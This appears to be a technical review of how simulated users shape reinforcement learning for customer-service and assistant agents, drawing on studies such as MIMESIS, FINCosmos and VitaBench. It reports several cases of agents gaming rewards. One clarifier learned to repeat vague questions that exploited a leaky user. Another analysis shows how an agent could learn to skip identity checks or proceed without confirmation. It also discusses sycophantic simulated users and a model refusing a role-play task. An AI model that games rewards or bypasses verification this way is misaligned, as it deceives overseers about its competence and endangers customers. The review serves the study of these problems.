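| Question | Reward, leaky user | Advantage, leaky user | Reward, strict user | Advantage, strict user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1.2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Precise | 0.6 | −1 | 0.6 | +1 |

Training with the leaky user discourages the precise question, even though that question got the right information. A reward for completing the task would have been the same for both questions if both led to success.

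This can happen even if the user leaks only some of the time. If a vague question earns a reward of 1.2 with probability q and otherwise nothing, its average reward is 1.2q, which exceeds 0.6 when q is above 50%.

The researchers describe the same pattern in preliminary runs with the standard user prompt, which includes an instruction to reveal information gradually. The user tended to treat a general question, such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", as a cue to reveal the next part of its goal. The clarifier quickly learned to ask such questions repeatedly. According to the researchers, this earned high rewards but failed in more complex situations that required precise questions, and it caused unnatural loops in the conversation.

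The simulated user arguably did nothing wrong. Its prompt required it to reveal its goal gradually, but didn't require it to wait for a specific question, and a real customer might well mention a gift card when asked if there is anything else. The problem came from combining this behaviour with a reward that credited the agent's question with whatever the user said next.

### The strict user

For the main training runs, the researchers wrote a stricter user prompt. The user should respond to vague or generic questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or ask the agent to be more specific. It should give information only in response to specific, relevant questions. The user should also ask "Who are you talking to?" if it receives placeholder text instead of a question, which suggests that the clarifier sometimes copied the placeholder from its own instructions.

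The researchers trained the clarifier with DAPO on 2,676 decision points from shop conversations, having it generate eight candidate responses at each. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played the strict user. In the tests, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played the user with the standard prompt.

The table gives the success rate with five agents, averaged over the shop and the airline. The trained clarifier is Qwen3-1.7B.

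| Agent | No clarifier (%) | Untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier (%) | Trained clarifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0 | 13.5 | 16.5 |

The trained clarifier helped every agent. The researchers report that it raised the average from 23.6% without clarification to 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 points, but the results for the separate agents average 27.0%, a gain of 3.4 points. On the 115 shop tasks, the gain was 1.4 points, or fewer than two tasks. On the 50 airline tasks, which the clarifier had not trained on, it was 5.4 points, or about three tasks.

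Training also made the clarifier more selective. With the Qwen3-8B agent, it asked 1.3 questions per task, compared with 4.2 before training.

The strict user also creates a problem. When it says "No, that's all" while it still has a gift card number to give, it makes a false statement and withholds something that many people would mention. An agent trained with this user learns that open questions are useless, but real customers may answer them with a second request that the agent had no reason to ask about. A less extreme prompt could have the user always respond to a vague question by asking for a more specific one, which would reveal nothing without misleading the agent.

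The strict prompt also leaves a gap, because a specific question that asks for the customer's name, address, payment method and preferred colour could extract as much as a vague one. The clarifier's instructions limit it to one concise question, but the reward doesn't penalise asking about everything at once.

### An account without a measurement

The paper gives no reward curve, success rate or count of vague questions for the preliminary runs, and it doesn't compare a clarifier trained with the strict user to one trained with the standard user. The only evidence that leakage spoiled the training is the researchers' own account. It is plausible, because the reward formula predicts this behaviour, but it doesn't show how large the harm was or how much of the final gain came from the strict prompt.

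The final tests would also have been poorly suited to showing the harm, because they used the standard prompt, under which vague questions tend to work. A clarifier that had learned to ask "anything else?" might have obtained plenty of information in the tests and failed only with a stricter simulated user or with people.

Even much better questions would also have done little to raise the success rate. When the user revealed its whole goal in the first message, the Qwen3-8B agent still solved only 18.0% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when it started from a vague request and had no clarifier. Most of its failures must have had causes other than missing information.

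Another comparison in the paper gives reason to doubt its small differences. The success rate fell to 12.8% when the researchers trained a clarifier on the log-probability after the answer, without subtracting the one before the question. But the log-probability before the question is the same for every candidate question at a given point, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. In the invented example, rewards of −0.8 and −1.4 produce the same advantages as 1.2 and 0.6. The two versions should therefore train identically under the published formulas. The five-point gap presumably comes from something else, such as how the software scores a decision not to ask, or from variation between training runs. If the gap is mostly variation between runs, the 2.4-point gain with the same agent could be as well.

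### Giving the user less to leak

A developer can also move information from the user to records available to the agent. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that order food, find local services and book travel for the same person over a long period. The person's preferences are spread through records of earlier conversations, searches and orders, which the agent reads or keeps in a memory, so the request itself can be short.

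In one task, the user has a meeting on the 26th and wants a coffee to stay alert. An earlier conversation shows that she can drink strong coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. The agent has to find this rule, notice that the request doesn't include the meeting time, and ask for it. If she mentions the time unprompted, the agent still has to find the rule. This holds only if the model that plays the user isn't given the list of preferences, since it could otherwise reveal the rule as well.

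In this design, a leak is less likely to give away the whole task, but it can still ruin the part that tests whether the agent asks questions. If the opening request mentions an afternoon meeting, the agent has no question left to ask. AppWorld-UL's fixed list of questions and answers gives the user less freedom to make this mistake.

The design also takes a lot of work to build. Chen and colleagues wrote the profiles and more than 2,000 preferences of 56 users by hand, and reviewed the generated histories. The design makes failures harder to interpret, too. Claude models averaged 27.4 out of 100 on tasks that required them to obtain a missing fact, compared with 46.0 on the other personalization tasks. But an agent can fail the coffee task because it didn't ask, never found the rule, or ignored it. Even when the researchers gave agents the correct preferences, Claude models scored only 51.2.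 In training, a reward of 0 would not show which mistake the agent had made.

### Stating only what the agent raises

The investor in FINCosmos keeps the whole strategy private but follows a stricter rule about revealing it. Cao and colleagues divide the strategy into separate items, such as how to choose stocks and when to sell. If S_t is the set of items the user has stated by turn t, and Q(a_t) is the set that the agent asks about or proposes in that turn, then

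S_t \ S_{t−1} ⊆ Q(a_t)

The user must not state anything new unless the agent has just raised it. "Anything else?" raises no particular item, so the user should add nothing new in reply. If the agent proposes something that conflicts with the strategy, the user may object and say what it wants instead. If a finished report departs from the strategy, the user names the part that is wrong without restating the strategy.

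The model that plays the user can break this rule. The evaluation records which items the user stated, but its measure of how well the agent asks is

share elicited = items stated after the opening / items not in the opening

The four agents with tools scored between 54% and 64%. The formula credits the agent with every item that came up after the opening request, even if the user volunteered it. If the user leaked anything, the agents asked for even less than the scores indicate.

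A developer could use the same sets to fix the information-gain reward. Any newly stated item outside Q(a_t) is a leak, and the developer could exclude leaked items from the goal when scoring the answer. A vague question would then earn no reward, even if the user leaked information in response. A judge would have to decide which items each question had raised, and the clarifier might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

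Under the pass rule in FINCosmos, an agent fails if its strategy misses a requirement the user has stated, but not if it misses one that never came up. Asking a question can therefore add a requirement that the agent might fail to meet. A leak can do the same, so an agent could lose its reward by overlooking a detail it never asked about. Keeping quiet is less of an advantage because the user objects to wrong strategies, which brings up some of the missing requirements.

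The rule also makes the investor withhold things a person might well volunteer, such as the conviction that everything should move into cash if losses reach 20%.

### Putting a price on disclosure

The strict prompt and the FINCosmos rule both restrict the user. It is also possible to charge the agent for what it learns. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, sort the user's private information into levels of sensitivity and give each a cost. For the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the levels are:

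| Cost | What the user's reply contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic facts about the account or booking |
| 2 | The customer's goals and conditions |
| 3 | A refusal or "I don't know" |
| 4 | Identifiers, such as a reservation number |
| 5 | The conditions for passing the test |

The user should give the least sensitive information that answers the question, and reveal more sensitive information only if the agent is stuck. After each reply, the model playing the user adds a tag with the highest sensitivity level it has disclosed. In the formal version of the problem, the agent tries to succeed while keeping the total disclosure of sensitive information below a limit.

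These penalties would not discourage the vague question, because they depend on the most sensitive item in a reply and not on the number of items. If a customer has four conditions, an agent that asks about them one at a time receives a penalty of 2 for each reply, or 8 in all, while an agent that gets all four from one vague question receives a penalty of 2. Only a strict user would discourage the vague question, because a refusal carries a penalty of 3. A penalty per item would remove this advantage, but it would also penalize the agent for details that the user volunteered for no reason.

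Ma and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise the agent's prompt, which covers when to ask in plain text and when to show a form. They chose which revisions to keep based only on task success. They reported the penalty for disclosure separately, as part of a score that also falls when the agent asks more questions. The revised prompt also improved this score in six of nine settings, but lowered it in two. On programming tasks, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2's success measure rose from 0.140 to 0.214 while the score fell from 0.089 to 0.076. So an agent rewarded only for success may learn to extract more information than it needs.

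The right penalty for getting information from the user also depends on how much that information helps. DeepSeek-V3.2's success measure rose from 0.135 to 0.387 when the researchers put the full description of a programming task into its prompt. Leaking that description could therefore change the reward far more than a leak would for the Qwen3-8B agent in τ-bench. If the penalty is too low, the agent will still try to extract everything, and if it is too high, the agent will guess instead of asking.

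The cost list also shows a risk in the brief itself, which tells the user how the test will be scored. Emma Kim, an airline customer, wants to cancel a reservation, and her brief includes the criterion that the agent should refuse. If the model playing Emma reveals this, it gives away the correct answer. A high cost penalizes the agent for the leak, but leaving the criterion out of the brief would prevent it. The cost levels also overlap, since Emma's user ID appears among the basic facts at cost 1, although identifiers are supposed to be at cost 4. Because the same model discloses the information and tags its cost, it can leak something and record the wrong cost.

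Ma and colleagues acknowledge that how real people disclose information is more complex and context-dependent than a fixed list of levels allows. Some of their simulated users also withhold a lot, including one that answers only very simple questions and says "I don't know" to anything that requires professional knowledge. On programming tasks, agents working with this user averaged between 0.016 and 0.028 on the success measure, depending on how they could ask. With a user who merely insisted on one question at a time, they averaged between 0.103 and 0.140. Training with the first user would teach an agent little about asking good questions, because it would get almost no reward whatever it asked.

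## Agents trained against different simulated users

A simulated user that keeps to its role, waits for questions and leaves at the right time ought to train a better agent than one that does not. Three studies from October 2026 test this by training the same agent with different simulated users and comparing the results. They follow two systems from 2025 that used a language model as the customer during reinforcement learning.

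### A model in the customer's place

*MUA-RL* (2025) trains agents on customer-service tasks like those of τ-bench. A language model plays the customer in every rollout, the agent's tool calls run on a working database, and the reward is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers eight kinds of task through one interface, including travel planning, τ-bench and persuasion, each with its own reward. In the persuasion task, the reward depends on how far the user's opinion has moved. Neither system's reward has a term for the user's conduct. Qian and colleagues reported that a stronger user model such as GPT-4o helped training, but that a cheaper open model was a workable substitute.

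A leak changes the score more easily when the reward favours speed. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of UserRL that discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per turn. Success at the agent's third message is then worth 0.8² = 0.64, and success at its fifth is worth 0.8⁴ = 0.41. Suppose the agent succeeds in all four attempts at a task, but finishes two of them at the third message instead of the fifth because the user volunteers details. If every success earned 1, all the advantages would be zero. With the discount, the two leaky attempts get advantages of +1 and the other two get −1, although the agent was equally skilful in all four. Training would then discourage questions that the agent needs to ask less talkative users.

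### MIMESIS and its difficult users

Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained their own user model, also called MIMESIS, in three stages. It first learned to predict people's messages from 21.2 million examples. It then learned to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had noted why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. In the last stage, reinforcement learning taught it 13 kinds of difficult behaviour found in those conversations. For example, the simulated user may judge the answer by a standard it never stated, add requirements once the agent has made progress, refuse to answer a clarifying question, or drop the matter before it is settled.

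The reward for these behaviours is

(2.0 × exhibited + 1.5 × well timed + 1.0 × natural + 0.5 × consistent with the task) / 5

The score is halved if the simulated user describes its assigned behaviour instead of acting it out. At first, the larger model did this in 41% of conversations, leaking its brief with phrases like "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". This largely stopped within 50 training steps. Consistency with the task counts for only a tenth of the score, so a simulated user that behaves as assigned but contradicts the facts of its case can still get 0.9.

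The researchers then froze the 9-billion-parameter version and used it as the user to train an agent, Qwen3-8B, on five of the UserRL environments. For comparison, they trained the same agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested the agents on all eight environments with nine user models that neither agent had trained with.

| Agent | Score with GPT-5.6 as user | Mean over nine users |
|---|---|---|
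| Untrained | 19.42 | 18.5 |
| GRPO, trained with GPT-5.5 (UserRL) | 26.85 | 26.1 |
| InfoPO, trained with MIMESIS | 27.70 | 26.6 |
| GRPO, trained with MIMESIS | 31.10 | 29.5 |
| GRPO and coaching, trained with MIMESIS | 32.39 | 31.1 |

With GPT-5.6 as the test user, the best agent scored 13 points higher than the untrained one. Training with GPT-5.5 as the user accounts for 7.4 of those points, replacing GPT-5.5 with another training user adds 4.3, and coaching adds 1.3. The training algorithm matters about as much as the training user. An agent trained with MIMESIS using InfoPO, which rewards turns that gain information, did barely better than one trained with GPT-5.5 using GRPO.

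The agent trained with MIMESIS did better than the other agent with all nine test users. These results aren't independent, because each test compares the same two agents. Phan and colleagues don't report how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

The overall scores are also hard to interpret. The paper says each is the mean over the eight environments, but it reports 26.85 for the UserRL agent with GPT-5.6 as the user, while the plain mean of the printed scores is 47.0. The scores in one environment are well above 100, so the researchers may have rescaled or weighted the results. Using plain means leaves the agents in the same order, but reduces the gain from coaching to only 0.15 points with GPT-5.6 as the user.

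The gains vary widely between environments. Averaged over the nine users, the score in FunctionGym rises from 6.3 to 20.5 when MIMESIS replaces GPT-5.5. In the environment based on τ-bench, which is closest to Mei Davis's shop, it rises only from 14.1 to 15.6, which would be about two of 165 tasks. With coaching, it falls back to 14.3. There is therefore little evidence that the more realistic customer trained a better customer-service agent.

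The agent trained with GPT-5.5 was less persuasive than the untrained agent with all eight test users that did not refuse the role, even though it had trained on persuasion. The agent trained with MIMESIS was more persuasive than the untrained agent with four of them, less persuasive with three, and equally persuasive with one. GPT-5.5 may have given in to weak arguments, as a sycophantic assistant would, and so taught the agent to use them. The researchers didn't examine this.

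Phan and colleagues argue that ordinary assistant models make the agent's work too easy. When three leading models played the customers, a GPT-5.5 agent solved 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 63.6% when people did. MIMESIS matched the human results much more closely. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also reports 63.6% with people, using an agent based on the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent, and a simulated user that lowers its score to 63.6% is harder to serve than real people are.

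### What the coaching changes

The coaching method keeps the simulated user the same but changes how the agent learns from it. After a conversation, a coach model reads one of the agent's replies, the simulated user's private thought about it, and the user's next message, then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. In one case, the agent was supposed to argue against mandatory climate disclosure but kept supplying arguments in its favour. The coach advised it to acknowledge the value of transparency, then ask whether transparency requires a law.

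A copy of the agent then rereads the original reply with the note in view. Each token of the reply gets a weight between 0 and 1:

g = σ(5 × [log P(token | conversation, note) − log P(token | conversation)])

Here σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The weight is 0.5 if the note doesn't change a token's probability, 0.97 if the note doubles it, and 0.03 if the note halves it. In addition to the usual GRPO update, training makes tokens with a high weight more likely. At deployment the agent has no notes and no access to anyone's thoughts.

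An agent can learn from coaching even when all attempts in a group have the same reward, which isn't possible with GRPO alone. But coaching also creates a new way for information to leak, because the user's thoughts may contain parts of its brief, and these can end up in the note. If a note reveals that the customer wants the refund on a gift card, the coached copy will favour a reply that guessed and offered a gift card over one that asked how the customer wanted the refund. Phan and colleagues did not check for this. They found that coaching raised the validation reward with two ordinary models as training users, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so its benefit doesn't depend on a realistic user.

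### Users who refuse

Claude Opus 5, one of the test users, refused to play its part in the persuasion environment. The task requires the model to hold a position, for instance that anti-ageing therapies should be available even if they are expensive, and report its opinion after each of the agent's arguments. Opus 5 returned no content on any of the 672 turns the researchers examined, and it refused again in all five cases when they re-sent a request separately. Given the same input, Claude Sonnet 5 played the user normally.

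The software replaced each missing reply with "I'm having trouble understanding your argument right now", left the opinion unchanged and gave a reward of 0. As a result, every agent, trained or untrained, scored 0.00 on persuasion when Claude Opus 5 simulated the user. Phan and colleagues mark these zeros as failures of the simulator.

These refusals happened during testing. In training, a simulated user that always refused would only waste computing time, but one that refused some of the time would distort what the agent learned. For example, if it tended to refuse when an argument touched on medicine, the agent would learn to avoid medical arguments, even good ones. The refusals are at least easy to detect, because the model's provider returns an explicit refusal code, so the training software could discard those attempts.

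MIMESIS itself can refuse in a way that no code reveals. In one τ-bench task, Aarav Anderson wants to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest available, and according to his brief he is reluctant to share information unless it is absolutely necessary. The human participant asked why the agent needed his name and zip code, then gave both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the name and zip code immediately. MIMESIS-9B repeatedly refused to identify itself, although the agent could not continue without this, and finally asked for a transfer.

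This customer withholds information that the agent requests. An agent that follows the shop's policy then can't change the order and scores 0, while one that changes the order without checking the customer's identity may end with a correct database and a reward of 1. Training with a simulated customer who exaggerates his love of privacy could therefore teach the agent to skip the identity check.

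### Users who grade the agent

An agent can also learn from the simulated user's opinion of it. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user writes a hidden assessment before each message. The assessment includes a first-person thought, whether the agent followed the instruction, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether the next message will criticize, praise or do neither.

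Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the training data by reading real conversations with ChatGPT and inferring what the user thought at each turn. The thoughts are therefore guesses, unlike the self-reports that Phan and colleagues used. About 14% of the 238,636 assessments preceded a complaint.

The researchers then trained an assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each of three simulated users built on the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The first was an assistant model prompted to play a user, the second had learned from real users' messages, and the third had also learned to write hidden assessments. The reward was the average rating over the conversation, given by either the simulated user or a separate 14-billion-parameter judge model. In the final test, the trained assistants answered 1,024 requests from WildBench, a public collection, with no simulated user involved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked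 each answer against a list of requirements.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | None | 28.78 ± 0.17 |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.79 ± 0.70 |
| Prompted | User's rating | 40.52 ± 0.24 |
| Trained on messages | Judge | 40.59 ± 0.19 |
| Trained with assessments | Judge | 41.08 ± 0.97 |
| Trained with assessments | User's rating | 41.44 ± 0.63 |

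Training with any of these simulated users raised the result by at least 11 points, and the results differed by less than two points between users. The margins in the table come from repeatedly sampling answers from the same trained assistant, so they leave out chance differences between training runs, which could be larger. Naous and colleagues suggest that training with more realistic users produced better assistants. The results are in the order that this would predict, but they are too close together to establish it.

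The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of simulated user. When a 3-billion-parameter model did the judging, the prompted user produced an assistant that met 32.51% of the requirements, and the user with assessments produced one that met 34.82%. Switching to the larger judge added six or seven percentage points, several times the gain from switching users. A developer with a limited budget should probably improve the reward before the user. Training with the user's rating also took less than half the computation of training with the larger judge.

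The test gave simulated users little opportunity to show the faults that customer-service agents encounter. A real person wrote the first message in each training conversation, and the simulated user added only two more. That gave it few chances to drift from its role, and it couldn't end the conversation early or prolong it because the software fixed the length.

However, role drift has a more direct effect when the simulated user sets the reward, because a user that is too lenient gives high ratings. The prompted 4-billion-parameter user criticized the assistant in only 42% of the cases where the real person had done so, compared with 55% for the user trained with assessments and 59% for the one trained on messages alone. On SimulatorArena conversations that people had rated, the simulated users' ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones, at 0.38 for the user trained with assessments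 and 0.24 for the prompted user.

Neither this study nor MIMESIS tested its trained agents on people. Both cite *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which kept the training method fixed and changed only the simulated user. Naous and colleagues report that it found training with simulated users fine-tuned on real conversations produced better assistants than training with prompted ones, and Phan and colleagues report that it tested the trained assistants with 283 people. That is better evidence that realistic simulated users help than tests in which language models again play the users, though it concerns assistants for collaborative work, not agents that change a shop's records.

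### Replies that never arrive

Bao and colleagues trained agents with simulated users after replacing sentences of the users' replies with "inaudible". Practice with these incomplete replies didn't clearly help on τ²-bench's shop tasks. It didn't clearly help with restaurant, hotel and train bookings in a test called ToolWOZ either. The table shows the success rates of agents with 4 and 2 billion parameters.

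| Agent and its training | Tested with full replies (%) | 20% hidden (%) | 40% hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, full replies | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 4B, 20% hidden | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 4B, 40% hidden | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| 2B, full replies | 74.9 | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| 2B, 20% hidden | 76.1 | 74.8 | 66.8 |
| 2B, 40% hidden | 71.2 | 67.7 | 62.1 |

Agents trained with 20% of sentences hidden scored about three points higher when 40% were hidden than agents trained with none hidden. This difference could be due to chance, since three training runs with the same settings differed by up to 6.1 points. Mixing different levels during training, or gradually hiding more, also brought no clear gain.

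The finding is weaker for the small agent. Later in the paper, three more runs with 40% of sentences hidden averaged 72.0% at that level, compared with 62.1% earlier. For those runs, the researchers used a validation test to pick the best checkpoint, and they did not repeat the training with full replies in the same way. But the 10-point difference is larger than any effect of the simulated user in the table.

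Bao and colleagues also looked at why the practice didn't help. A prompt that warned the agent about incomplete replies made it ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, yet success hardly changed. They then took 150 conversations in which a hidden sentence seemed to contain something the agent needed, and continued each from that point in several ways. Restoring the sentence raised the reward by 11 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, but asking whenever anything was hidden recovered only 12%. A later check found that 45 of the 150 cases were wrongly labelled, and in the other 105, one request recovered 25%. So the agent struggled more with knowing which missing detail mattered than with asking enough questions.

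These results suggest that an agent doesn't always learn more from a user who tells it less. Missing information gives the agent a reason to ask questions, but a user helps teach it to ask only if good questions are reliably rewarded. Missing information also makes some attempts fail whatever the agent does, and GRPO doesn't distinguish those failures from ones the agent caused.

A user who answers only when asked meets that condition much better than one whose replies get lost. If Mei Davis withholds her zip code until asked, only an agent that asks will get it. When the software hides sentences in her replies, the agent may ask the right question and still not get the answer. The agent can also tell from the word "inaudible" that something is missing, while a customer who hasn't mentioned her zip code gives no such sign. The software never hides any of the opening message, so the agent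 still sees everything the user leaks there.

The reward shaped the agents' habits in both conditions. Before training, when the customer's "yes" was in a hidden sentence, the 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with full replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward checks only the final database, and the customer's answer in training had presumably almost always been yes, so the agent gained nothing by waiting to hear it. Users of the agent trained with 40% of sentences hidden said 28.7 sentences per conversation instead of 19.1, without sending more messages. This suggests that the agent had learned to make them repeat themselves.

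Bao and colleagues made the weaker user more useful for training by changing how the agent's actions receive credit. In their method, STAGPO, the agent writes a private note before each action about what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to get it. The software finds turns in different attempts where the notes describe the same situation, and compares what happened next. Asking for a missing date can then receive more credit than booking without it, even if the attempts otherwise went the same way. With this method, small agents trained with 40% of sentences hidden scored 75.7% to 77.4% on ToolWOZ with the same share hidden, compared with 72.2% and 73.6% for those trained with full replies. For the larger agent, the gap was under one point. Without a short preliminary round of imitation, the method did worse than plain GRPO. The value of training with a weak user may therefore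 depend on how precisely the algorithm can locate the agent's mistakes.

### What each comparison changes

To show that a particular fault in the simulated user harms the agent, a comparison must vary that fault and keep everything else the same. None of these comparisons does this for role drift, goal leakage or conversation endings.

| Comparison | What differs in training | What it says about the three faults |
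|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as user | The whole user model, including style, disclosure, patience and endings | Nothing about any one of them |
| With or without coaching | How the agent learns, with the same user | Nothing |
| Prompted or trained Gemma user, same judge | The whole user model | Nothing about drift or leakage; conversation length is fixed |
| Judge's or user's rating, same user | The source of the reward | Nothing |
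| Full or partly hidden replies | How much of the user's text reaches the agent | Effect of lost information, not of early disclosure |

The last comparison is the best controlled because the user model, its brief and its instructions are the same in both conditions. The software never hides a stop signal, so any tendency to leave early is present in both. Bao and colleagues chose this design after an exploratory comparison of two sizes of user model gave no clear answer. After four rounds of training in that earlier comparison, each agent did better with the user it had trained with. After eight, the two agents scored the same with the larger user (44.1%), and the one trained with the larger user was slightly ahead with the smaller.

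To isolate the effect of leakage, a researcher would need two simulated users that differ only in when they reveal their brief, and would train a separate agent with each. Liu and colleagues built such a pair for companion chatbots, one with conditions on disclosure and one without, but used it only to test agents that were already trained. A similar experiment on how conversations end could use the same user model in both conditions and, in one of them, have the software withhold the stop signal until the agent had finished its work.
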